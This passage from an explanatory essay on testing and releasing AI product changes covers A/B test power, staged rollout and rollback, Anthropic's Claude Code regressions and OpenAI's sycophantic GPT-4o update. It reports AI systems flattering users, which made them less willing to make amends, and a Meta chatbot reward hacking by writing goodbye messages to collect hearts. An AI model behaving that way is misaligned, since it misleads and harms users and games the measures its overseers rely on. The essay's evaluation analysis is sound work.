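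Even with equal block rates, the two classifiers may block different messages. Suppose each blocks 10,890 messages, as in the example, but only 6,000 of these are the same. Then 4,890 messages become blocked and 4,890 become allowed, and the team has to label a sample of each group. If the newly blocked group contains 100 violations and the newly allowed group contains 40, the new classifier catches 60 more violations and wrongly blocks 60 fewer messages, even though the block rate is unchanged.

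Replacing the main model can have a similar effect on a classifier that reads replies. The classifier Cunningham and colleagues describe checks a reply repeatedly as the model writes it, so longer replies have more chances to cross the threshold. A team that upgrades its model should recheck the block rate even if it hasn't changed the classifier.

### When users respond to the new threshold

Stored traffic comes from people using the product under the old threshold, and some will behave differently under the new one. A user who gets a wrong block may reword the question and try again, producing several blocked messages, or may leave. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

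These departures can make a threshold look better over time. If the product loses 10% of the acceptable messages in the worked example after the change but keeps all the violations, wrong blocks fall from 19,980 to 17,982, and violations rise from 4.5% to 5.0% of blocked messages. A dashboard would show the classifier becoming more accurate when the product had actually lost customers.

Loosening a threshold can bring back users who had been avoiding the product. A team might calculate from stored messages that a change will cut fallbacks on biology questions by 85%. But if returning biologists triple the number of such questions, fallbacks will fall by only 55%. To measure how users react, the team would have to run both thresholds at the same time on randomly chosen groups of users.

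## What an A/B test on users can and cannot detect

Stored conversations can't show how people will react to a change, so a team eventually has to try it on real users. In an A/B test, the team randomly assigns users to the old or new version, so any difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the change. If the team let users opt in instead, it would be comparing its most enthusiastic users with everyone else.

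Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, examine when language models can replace users in a test. They conclude that a test on people is correct "by design" and a test on models "only by assumption". The assumptions are weaker if the team can calibrate the models' responses against those of real people, but they are hardest to justify where using models would help most. The researchers work at Spotify, which can test on many users, but their argument doesn't depend on that.

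A live test can catch a change that only looks better offline. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes eight releases of Meta's social chatbots that the company tested on users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Before version 12 went live, a model trained to predict people's preferences chose version 12's replies over its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on user conversations, well above the usual 50% to 65%. In the live test, users were active about as often as before (+0.05%), but active users used the product 2.9% less. Training had raised version 12's scores from the preference model without making it more appealing to users. On internal conversations, the same model had chosen version 12's replies only 43.7% of the time, but Meta took this warning seriously only after the live test.

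### Assigning users, conversations or messages

Assigning a version to each message gives the most observations, but a reply may then follow one written by the other version and continue in its style. Assigning by conversation avoids this, and because one person may use both versions, differences between people partly cancel. But if a bad reply makes someone stop using the product, the lost visits count against both versions. To measure whether people come back, the team has to assign by user.

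A user's messages aren't independent, because some people react to many replies and most never react. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a test at Meta of models trained to attract heart reactions, which users gave to about 0.1% of replies. They assigned users at random but calculated significance as if each of a million prompts per version were independent. A moderately trained model got 9.7% more hearts than the ordinary one (p = 0.034), and a strongly trained one got 28% more.

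If the average user sent ten prompts, a correlation of 0.02 between one user's prompts would give a design effect of 1.18, which would raise the first result's p-value just above the usual 5% threshold. The second result would stay significant even with a design effect of almost 9, so it is probably real.

A safer analysis calculates one number for each user, then compares the averages across users. Nie and colleagues do this with two measures, breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of periods in the test week in which a user was active, and depth is the average amount of use among users who were active at all.

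Depth can be misleading because the version affects which users stay active. Suppose 500 users send 40 messages a week and another 500 send 4, for an average of 22. If the new version drives away half of the light users, the average among the remaining users rises to 28, though nobody sends more messages. Breadth would fall, which is a good reason to report both.

### Ratings, side-by-side choices and return visits

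Ratings arrive immediately, but few users leave them. Han and colleagues found that each ten-point increase in the share of replies that a new user marked with a heart on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the product in the second week, and a similar increase in thumbs-down ratings was associated with 7% lower odds. These correlations don't show that a version that collects more hearts will keep more users, because people who like the product would both leave hearts and return.

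Some products show two replies to the same message and ask the user to choose. This removes the effect of differences between people and questions, but it measures a first impression. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, then chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic system got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected if all three had equal appeal. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful.

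Return visits are harder to influence with pleasant wording and matter more to the company, but they are slow to measure and depend on many things besides the quality of the replies.

### How a rare fault disappears in an average

Suppose an edit makes a bank's assistant give the wrong deadline for disputing a card payment. Disputes come up in 0.5% of conversations, and the complaint rate in those conversations rises from 2% to 10%. The rate stays at 2% in all other conversations, so the overall complaint rate rises only from 2.00% to 2.04%. Detecting that increase with 80% power takes about 1.9 million conversations per arm. If the bank has 100,000 conversations a day and assigns 10% of them to each arm, as Meta typically does, the test would take more than six months.

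The number of conversations the test needs grows with the square of the dilution. If disputes made up 0.25% of conversations instead of 0.5%, it would need four times as many. Measuring something closer to the fault greatly reduces the number needed.

| What the bank compares | Old version | New version | Conversations per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints in all conversations | 2.00% | 2.04% | 1.9 million |
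| Complaints in conversations about disputes | 2% | 10% | 27,000 (of which 134 are about disputes) |
| Wrong deadlines flagged by a judge with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity | 1.0% | 1.4% | 12,000 |
| Wrong deadlines counted without error | 0% | 0.5% | 1,600 |

For the second row, the bank has to select conversations by what the customer asked before either version answered. If it selected them by the assistant's replies, the edit could affect which conversations end up in each group, and the two groups would no longer be alike.

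A golden case that asks for the deadline would also reveal the fault, without giving any customer a wrong answer. But all of these methods require someone to have thought of disputes beforehand. The overall complaint rate also covers faults that nobody foresaw, though it reveals only common or severe ones.

Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, published an example of dilution in *Improving agent with semantic search* (Heule, Jia and Jain, 2025). Two groups of users had the same model, but it could search code by meaning in only one group. In offline tests, the search tool had improved accuracy on questions about code by 12.5% on average. In the live test, users with the tool kept 0.3% more of the assistant's code, and 2.6% more in projects with at least 1,000 files. Cursor says the overall effect was small because many requests don't need a search. If results are equally noisy in both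 cases, detecting a 0.3% effect takes about 75 times as many requests as detecting a 2.6% effect. Cursor published no sample sizes or confidence intervals, so outsiders can't tell how certain either figure is.

Companies rarely publish power analyses for chat products, but *Monte Carlo Power Analysis for Small-System A/B Trials* (Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues, 2026) covers a related case, a daily email of recommended news. Many subscribers never click on anything and a few click often, so the researchers simulated thousands of experiments from a model of past clicks instead of using a standard formula. Detecting a 50% increase in the odds that a reader clicks on at least one article in an email takes 300 to 400 users per arm, and a 30% increase takes 750 to 800.

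In their fitted model, the 50% increase raises the share of emails with a click from about 8% to 12%. With one email per user, the usual formula gives about 1,100 users per arm, so sending each user several emails cuts the number of users needed by about two-thirds. These effects are much larger than most prompt edits would produce.

Teams sometimes run small tests anyway and look for a consistent direction. Nie and colleagues tested three early versions on too few users to exclude zero effect in every case, but took confidence from gains in all three. If the changes had no effect, a given measure would still rise in all three tests one time in eight.

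### When the measure rewards the fault

The wrong deadline increases complaints only slightly, so a small test may miss the increase, but a large enough one will detect it. Flattery can raise the metric the team uses to judge quality. When it does, adding users won't expose the problem, just as running more trials won't correct a judge that prefers flattery.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who got the sycophantic model became 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The paper's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that they rated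 its replies 9% higher in quality, a difference of 0.27 to 0.66 points on a seven-point scale (95% interval). A team that ran this as an A/B test with quality as its measure would have had enough data to detect the difference and would have released the sycophantic model.

Meta's experiment with heart reactions shows the same failure in a live product. The model trained strongly on hearts received 28% more of them (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁹), but its helpfulness score, from a separate model trained on expert judgments, fell by 16%. Its replies were more cheerful, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, sometimes when the user had given no sign of leaving. Users often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation, so the model had learned to write closing messages. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking and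 limit it by giving hearts less weight in training.

Some measures don't favor a sycophantic assistant. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated an objective assistant lower on respect than a strongly sycophantic one (3.66 against 4.47), but their conversations with the two were about equally long (3.57 and 3.28 exchanges). An A/B test that measured only conversation length would neither have favored the sycophantic assistant nor detected its sycophancy.

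An A/B test can miss a fault because it has too little data or because its measure doesn't get worse when the fault is present. To tell which, a team can ask what would happen to the measure if every reply had the fault at full strength. If every customer got the wrong deadline, complaints would rise sharply, so the test only needs more data. If every reply flattered the user, ratings might rise, and adding users would not help. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which flattered users, did well in its A/B test. A fault at full strength takes only a few hundred people to measure, so the team could try this with consenting paid volunteers, as Cheng and colleagues did. If the measure moves the wrong way, the team needs a different one, such as the share of replies in each arm that a validated judge marks as flattering.

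### Looking at the results early

A team that checks its results every day and stops at the first significant difference will have a false-alarm rate far above 5%, because each check is another chance for a random difference to look significant. With five evenly spaced checks, the rate is about 14%, and with ten it is about 19%. But a team shouldn't have to wait until the end of the test to withdraw a version that is hurting people.

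One solution is to plan the looks and require much stronger evidence at the early ones. In the O'Brien–Fleming design with five looks, the difference has to exceed 4.6 standard errors at the first look but only 2.04 at the last. The false-alarm rate stays at 5%, and the largest sample the test might need grows by only about 3%. The option to stop early reduces the sample by about 18% on average if the true effect is the size the team planned for, and by about half if it is twice that size.

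Other methods, including the e-values that Madras and colleagues used, let a team check the results at any moment. With e-values, if the versions don't differ, a $1 bet that they do has at most a 5% chance of ever growing to $20, however often the team checks. Checking at any moment can require up to about twice the sample of a test with one planned analysis. It is most useful for stopping a harmful version, so the team could check continuously for harm and evaluate benefits only at the end.

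Bandit methods shift traffic toward the better version while the test is still running. A simple one sends 90% of traffic to whichever version has done best so far and assigns the rest at random. McClendon, Venkatesh and Morinelli (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Model Deployment*, tested such methods on predicting wages and detecting fraud, and found that they matched or beat traditional methods, including A/B tests. Those tasks have correct answers, so a program can score each prediction. If a chat product used ratings as the score, a bandit would send more and more users to the version that flatters them.

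### Many measures and noisy users

If a team tests 20 unrelated measures at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% limit by 20 brings that back below 5%, but each measure then needs about 1.9 times as many users, which would raise the bank's 1.9 million conversations to 3.7 million. Most teams do better to choose one or two deciding measures in advance. For measures that guard against harm, a team may prefer to accept the extra false alarms, since investigating a false alarm takes less work than repairing the damage from a missed problem.

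Teams can also reduce noise by subtracting the part of each user's result that their behavior before the test predicts. This cuts the variance by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between past and present behavior. With a correlation of 0.7, which is plausible for frequency of use, the test needs about half as many users. Past complaints predict future complaints much less well, and a correlation of 0.1 reduces the number of users needed by only 1%. The method therefore helps with return visits among existing users but does almost nothing for a rare fault, where restricting the comparison to the affected conversations reduces the number of users needed far more.

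### Short tests and slow effects

Meta evaluated the results of its chatbot tests after one week. Han and colleagues, also at Meta, define retention as activity between the eighth and fourteenth days after a person first uses the product, so a one-week test of new users would end before retention could be measured. A short test may also pick up a novelty effect, in which some people use a product more for a few days simply because it has changed.

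To detect slow effects, a team can keep a small group of users on the old version for months after everyone else has moved to the new one. If the team holds back 1% of users, the comparison is about as precise as an A/B test with 2% of users in each arm. Running the original test for longer adds relatively little precision, because most of the users who appear in the additional weeks are already in the test.

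Some effects never appear in the product's records, however long the test runs. For example, a chat company's logs don't show when a user decides not to apologize. Cheng and colleagues measured people's willingness to apologize by asking them.

### Testing on people who don't know

Cheng and colleagues recruited participants for research and restricted the discussions to fairly minor conflicts in order to limit distress. A company that runs an A/B test usually informs its users only through a general clause in its terms of service, and it can't restrict what they discuss.

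The best defense of such tests is that a company could otherwise change its product for everybody at once without asking, which may be worse. A test exposes fewer people and measures whether the change hurts them. This is a good argument when the team believes the change is an improvement and would otherwise have released it. The argument is weak, though, if the team already suspects harm and wants to measure it on customers. To find the wrong deadline through complaints, the bank would have to give wrong information in about 9,700 conversations. Replay or a golden case could reveal the same error without misinforming anyone, so the bank has no good reason to look for a suspected fault in a live test first.

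Asking for consent can change the result, because people who know that a version may flatter them will probably discount its praise. The test will then underestimate the effect on everyone else. A company could instead invite users to join a permanent group that gets experimental versions without knowing which ones, and tell them afterwards what it tested. The results would describe volunteers, who may be more confident with the technology than other users. That loss of accuracy seems acceptable when a change has a real chance of causing harm.

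User consent doesn't cover everyone a test affects. If a flattering version leads a user not to apologize after a quarrel, the other person is also worse off, and may never have used the product.

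## Staged release, monitoring and rollback

An A/B test has to expose enough people to a change to measure its effect. A team that has already decided to release the change can expose fewer people at first, so that an unforeseen fault does less damage before somebody notices it.

### From a hidden run to full release

A shadow run sends live requests to both versions but shows users only the old version's replies. It can reveal problems under real load, such as crashes, slowdowns or far more refusals. It can't show how users react to the new replies, which is what an A/B test measures. The team also pays for two answers to every request, and it has to stop the new version from taking actions, or a customer might get two refunds.

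A staged release might go to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. The early users are often staff, volunteers or people in one country, so they may differ from other users in ways unrelated to the change, unlike the randomly assigned groups in an A/B test.

A soak period, or waiting period, is a fixed time during which the team doesn't widen the release, so that slow faults have time to appear. The length of an A/B test, by contrast, depends mainly on how much data the team needs. A rollback, such as OpenAI's after the April 2025 GPT-4o update, returns users to the old version but doesn't measure the effects of the change.

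### How long to wait

Suppose a product has 10 million conversations a day. The team gives the new version to 1% of them, or 100,000 a day, compares these with an equal number on the old version, and grades all of them correctly. Detecting a doubling in a behavior's rate from 0.1% to 0.2% takes 23,500 conversations per version, which arrive in less than six hours. Detecting a doubling from 1 in 100,000 takes about 2.4 million per version, or more than three weeks. Grading far more of the old version's conversations would shorten that to about two weeks at best, because the new version would still get only 100,000 conversations a day.

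If the judge has 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the wait for the more common behavior grows from six hours to almost three days. For the rarer one, it grows to about 68 years, so the team would need people to check the judge's flags.

Detecting a doubling in the rate of either behavior takes about 24 extra cases, whatever share of traffic gets the new version. A smaller share spreads those cases over a longer time, but it reduces the number that occur between detection and rollback. If the team needs a day to confirm the result and reverse the change, there are about 100 extra cases of the more common behavior that day at a 1% share and 10,000 at full release.

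These times assume that the fault can appear from the start. Some faults appear only after a particular condition occurs. For example, a fault that affects only sessions left idle for an hour will not appear in the first half hour, however much traffic there is.

### The Claude Code caching bug

Anthropic released a fault of this kind in Claude Code on 26 March 2026. The program normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so the model can see why it made its earlier edits. Anthropic's servers also keep a processed copy of the conversation, called a cache, which makes the next request less expensive. They delete the copy after a period of inactivity, and the next request must process the whole conversation again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites an extreme example from Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code. In a conversation of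 900,000 tokens, one message after an hour's break could use up a large part of a customer's allowance.

The change was supposed to reduce this cost by dropping the older reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, and then keeping everything again. Because of a bug, the program dropped reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. A message sent while Claude was using a tool started a new turn, so Claude also lost its reasoning about the current task. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The missing reasoning also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits unusually fast.

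The change passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company and concerned how the servers queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested public builds. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

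Anthropic calls idle sessions a corner case, but Willison estimates that he spends more time in them than in new ones, and he had 11 open when he wrote about the bug. A test could have caught the bug by moving the clock forward an hour, continuing the session for several turns and counting the blocks of reasoning in each request. Monitoring might also have caught it, since cache misses in resumed sessions should have risen sharply and can be counted without a judge. Anthropic doesn't say whether it tracked them.

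Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. With access to the relevant code repositories, the reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 but not when it used Opus 4.6. That is encouraging, but it is only one bug, and Anthropic doesn't say how often the reviewer flags correct changes.

### Why three faults looked like one vague decline

The caching bug overlapped with the lower default effort, and the length limits followed a few days later.

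| Fault | Dates in 2026 | Who got it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April | Users of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 who kept the default |
| Dropped reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Users of the same models who resumed an idle session |
| Length limits | 16 to 20 April | Users of Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 |

On 1 April, two faults were active: a lower default effort setting and a caching bug that affected resumed idle sessions. Someone who had raised the effort setting and worked in short sessions would have met neither and seen nothing wrong. A colleague who kept the default and resumed a session after lunch would have met both and described a serious decline. Anthropic reversed the lower default on 7 April but did not fix the caching bug until 10 April, so someone who resumed idle sessions could still see a decline after others thought the problem was over.

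Such faults are also hard to see in an average, as the bank's wrong deadline was. Suppose 10% of sessions resume after an idle hour, and the bug lowers their success rate from 80% to 60%. The overall rate falls only from 80% to 78%, which takes about 6,500 graded sessions per version to detect. Detecting the drop among resumed sessions alone takes about 80 of them per version.

### An outside audit of session logs

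In early April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, filed a long complaint on GitHub. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* explains how readers connected the account to her. Ben Vanik, another programmer, posted a copy of the audit behind the complaint, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). In it, he says that Claude produced the analysis from his logs, which cover 6,852 sessions from 30 January to 1 April.

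Up to 12 February, Claude read 6.6 files per edit. Between 8 and 23 March it read 2.0, and the share of edits to files it hadn't recently read had risen from 6.2% to 33.7%. Vanik also wrote a script to catch Claude stopping early or denying responsibility for errors. It fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. That contrast is weaker than it looks because he added each phrase after a specific incident, so the script was built to match the later behavior.

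The audit attributes the decline to a change that hid Claude's reasoning from users. Vanik's logs show this change spreading like a staged release, with about 1.5% of reasoning blocks hidden on 5 March, 25% on 7 March, 58% on 8 March and all of them by 12 March. Cherny, posting as bcherny on the forum Hacker News, disputed this explanation. He said the change affected only the display, but agreed that two others, the lower default effort and adaptive thinking, would have affected how long the model reasoned. Adaptive thinking arrived with Opus 4.6 on 9 February and lets the model decide how long to reason.

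The audit's figures support Cherny about the display change. By its estimate, the typical length of Claude's reasoning had already fallen by 67% in late February, before the program hid any of it. But the timing also fits poorly with Anthropic's later account, because files read per edit fell from 6.3 to 2.8 between the weeks of 2 and 16 February, before any of the three confirmed faults existed. InfoQ says the symptoms align closely with those faults, but the caching bug affected only the last week of the data, and the length limits came after the data ended.

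Adaptive thinking fits the dates better. Cherny read five transcripts from another user and found that the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, although the user had set effort to high. He said Anthropic was investigating, but the company's published account doesn't list adaptive thinking as a cause. A change in Vanik's work may also explain part of the March decline, since he went from at most three simultaneous sessions in February to between five and ten or more, across ten projects.

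The audit also suggests that Anthropic was rationing reasoning to save computing capacity. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that the company denied this. The audit's hourly analysis is inconclusive. After 8 March, Claude reasoned about 18% less outside working hours than during them, the opposite of what users had suspected, but the busy early evening was among the times when it reasoned least.

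### Three server faults in 2025

Anthropic had faced similar complaints the previous summer. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the systems that run the company's models. From 5 August 2025, a routing error sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer conversations. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change made the error more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a run of bad replies while others had none.

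In late August, a configuration error made some models put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. At about the same time, new code exposed a compiler fault that could remove the most likely next token from consideration. Engineers had removed a workaround that hid this fault because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

Anthropic had released changes to small groups first and run its usual benchmarks, but Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and the decline didn't show up in the benchmarks. The small share of affected requests would also have made detection hard. If misrouting cut the success rate from 80% to 60% on affected requests, and 0.8% of requests were affected, the average would fall by 0.16 percentage points, which would take about 980,000 graded requests per version to detect. If 16% were affected, about 2,600 per version would be enough. A counter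 of requests arriving at the wrong kind of server would have shown the error at either level without grading any replies.

The company promised evaluations that better distinguish working from broken systems, and continuous quality tests on its live servers. The server tests probably wouldn't have caught the 2026 faults, which were in Claude Code itself and didn't affect the servers.

### Stronger checks or faster reversal

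In April 2026 Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public build of Claude Code. It also promised a better automated code reviewer, tools that make prompt changes easier to audit, and an account on X where it would explain product decisions. It said that any change that could make Claude less capable for some other benefit would get a waiting period, broader evaluations and a gradual release.

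These promised measures address the length limits better than the caching bug. Anthropic saw the caching change as an efficiency improvement, so the new rule might not have required a waiting period for it. Staff using the public build might also have missed the bug, because the display experiment hid it in most command-line sessions.

Waiting a week on each change is difficult for a product that changes often. Anthropic, for example, released versions of Claude Code on both 17 and 18 April. Several changes will be waiting at once, and users will get overlapping changes. The team can still separate their effects by turning each change on for an independently chosen random tenth of users, because users with and without one change will then be equally likely to have the others.

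Software engineers have long disagreed about whether to put more effort into checks before release or into quick detection and reversal afterwards. No test suite covers every state a product can reach, and the caching bug got through almost every kind of check a company can run. Long checks also delay fixes. But a team can reverse a change quickly only if it knows which change caused the problem. Undoing everything since early March would have removed many good changes.

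Anthropic has sometimes been slow to reverse changes. The length limits lasted 4 days, the caching bug 15 and the lower default effort 34. Neither slow detection nor technical difficulty explains much of the last delay, since users complained soon after the change and reversing it meant changing a setting. Agreeing in advance on the result that triggers a rollback would shorten this kind of delay.

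It isn't always necessary to prove what caused a fault before rolling back. In September 2025 Anthropic also withdrew the code that triggered the compiler fault from Sonnet 4, although it couldn't reproduce the fault on that model. Rolling back without proof is sensible when the old version is known to work and is easy to restore. Stronger checks before release matter more when a fault would take weeks to show up, or when its harm would continue after the fault was fixed.

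### What a rollback leaves behind

Anthropic's fixes changed how Claude Code worked from then on, but the code it had already written stayed in customers' projects. One user on Hacker News estimated that he had lost about a day's work because of the lower default. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some customers canceled their subscriptions. It also cites Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, whose team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Kennedy warned that inexperienced developers wouldn't notice the defects.

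Some of the evidence of damage is weak. Nolan cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks. But the older Opus 4.1 did so in 51% and Sonnet 4.5 in 50%, so these tests show almost no decline.

Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits on 23 April, which made up for some of the lost usage but not for the lost time. In other products the harm may be impossible to repair. If a bank's assistant gives the wrong deadline for disputing a payment, correcting the prompt won't help a customer who has already missed the real deadline. A bank that records which version produced each reply can at least find those customers and contact them.

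A rollback may also be incomplete. Open conversations still contain the faulty version's replies, which the model may keep imitating. InfoQ reports that a Reddit user claimed Claude Code's system prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic said it had removed the limits. The user may have seen other, older instructions. A team can check the rollback by comparing the exact text that reaches the model with the text from before the change.

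### What users' reports add

Anthropic says users who sent feedback from inside Claude Code, or posted reproducible examples, made it possible to find the 2026 faults. Such reports can reveal conditions the team never tested. They also give engineers conversations to examine, which matters because in 2025 Anthropic's privacy rules limited access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Cherny used the five transcripts he read to match invented facts to particular turns, which he could not have done from a rise in complaints alone.

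Reports are much less useful for estimating how common a fault is. People often complain that a model has got worse, and some start looking for faults after reading that others have found them. A rise above the usual number of complaints is still informative if the team can connect it to a change. Negative reports jumped on 29 August 2025, the day of the load-balancing change, but Anthropic didn't connect the two at the time. Recording the version and settings with each report, and keeping a dated list of every change, would make such connections easier to see. The audit also suggests counting how often users type corrections such as "no, keep going", which would include people who never file a report.

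Users report fewer problems if they think they are at fault. Nolan writes that Anthropic's early messages implied that users were largely to blame. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need information during an incident, not just an explanation weeks later. Even a short notice that Anthropic was investigating would have given customers a reason to review Claude's recent edits before building on them.

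## Why the GPT-4o update of April 2025 passed its tests

The Claude Code faults took weeks to find because each one affected only some sessions. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 passed OpenAI's tests, but its fault showed up in ordinary conversations, and users found it within a weekend. GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week.

### What OpenAI changed, and when

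*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2 May 2025) explains how the company updates a model. OpenAI first trains the model on good example replies, then uses reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

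Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, as well as safety tests that focused mostly on harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, in what the company calls a "vibe check". OpenAI then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, measuring their ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use.

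Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, draw on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that engineers made many candidate versions and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. Users preferred the replies of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

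OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) confirms that all users had an older version by late Tuesday.

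HH was a retrained model, not a prompt edit, so finding the cause of a fault takes longer. A team can delete a line from a prompt and measure again within hours, but to remove a reward signal it has to repeat some of the training. Detecting the fault is much the same in both cases, because golden sets, A/B tests and human testers check only the product's behavior. A prompt that made the model flatter users would have passed the same checks. It might even have been harder to notice, since OpenAI says that system prompts affect a model's replies less than retraining does.

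### The argument for releasing it

OpenAI's decision was reasonable if five things were true:

- The stored tests covered the behaviors that matter.
- Changes that look good separately are safe in combination.
- If users approve of a change, it is good for them.
- The A/B test was large enough and long enough.
- Good measurements should outweigh testers' impressions.

The company never set out its reasoning this way, but its account implies each of these assumptions.

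### Whether the stored tests covered the right behaviors

When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update of April 2025, it had no release test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, discouraged it. OpenAI's research on emotional reliance had not become part of the release process either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

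A test for sycophancy doesn't have to be large. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, all from posters the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the 11 models tested told the poster they were not in the wrong in 51% of cases. Detecting a rise in that rate from 50% to 60% after an update would take about 385 posts per version, with 80% power. Reddit's verdicts reflect mostly American norms, but that matters less when a team compares two versions on the same posts.

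The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had been too sycophantic. These include GG, the late-March version that HH replaced, so a test of HH against GG would have measured only the latest increase. If a team accepts any update that raises the rate of flattery by less than 4 points, five updates that each raise it by 3 points will all pass, and the rate will have risen by 15 points. To prevent this, the team can set a fixed limit on the rate, or keep comparing new versions with one from before the first update.

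### Whether the combination was safe

OpenAI tests many small training changes separately and then combines them into one model. It says each change in the April update looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

This could happen even if the rewards simply add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores a flattering reply 1 point below a plain one, and each of three new signals scores it 0.4 points above. With any one new signal added, the plain reply still scores 0.6 points higher. With all three, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points higher, and training starts to push the model toward flattery.

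But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to a single change, which gave too much weight in training to conversations users liked. If so, that change may have been harmful by itself, and its separate test missed the harm because nobody was measuring flattery. OpenAI has published no results for the update with each change removed, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. OpenAI did evaluate the combined model before releasing it, but those evaluations didn't measure flattery either.

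### Whether approval shows that a change is good for users

The update's training rewarded replies that earned good ratings, and the A/B test then counted good ratings, so the test was partly a check that the training had worked.

Choosing the candidate with the highest approval also tends to favor flattery. Suppose approval depends equally on usefulness and flattery, and five candidates vary independently in both. The winner will on average be about 0.8 standard deviations more flattering than a typical candidate, even if nobody intended that.

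Experiments suggest that people rate flattering advice highly even when it doesn't serve them well. Cheng and colleagues had 804 people read about a dispute in which crowdsourced opinion had judged one person to be in the wrong, followed by a reply that either sided with that person or agreed with the crowd. Participants answered as if they were that person. Those who read the flattering reply judged their conduct about 2 points more favorably on a seven-point scale and were 28% less willing to make amends. They also rated the reply's quality 9% higher, the same difference as in the researchers' experiment with live conversations. The flattering model in that experiment endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do, so the preference does not depend on extreme praise.

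The preference for sycophantic responses also lasts over weeks of use. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports an experiment that randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic version consistently found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards. They also reported lower satisfaction with their real social interactions than people with the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), but the difference was small, the measure was exploratory, and the two groups spent about as much time with other people.

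More flattery doesn't always earn higher ratings, however. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, an ordinary assistant scored highest on average for satisfaction (4.41) and trust (4.26), while one designed to be objective scored 3.76 and 3.73. People seem to have disliked losing warmth more than they valued extra flattery.

Users in the A/B test may have liked HH, which the public ridiculed, partly because they judged replies one at a time, when praise is pleasant, while people on social media saw dozens of examples side by side. Those who complained were also OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not be typical, and quite possibly most users liked HH. It was still a regression by the definition used here, because it violated a standard that OpenAI had published.

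### Whether the test was large and long enough

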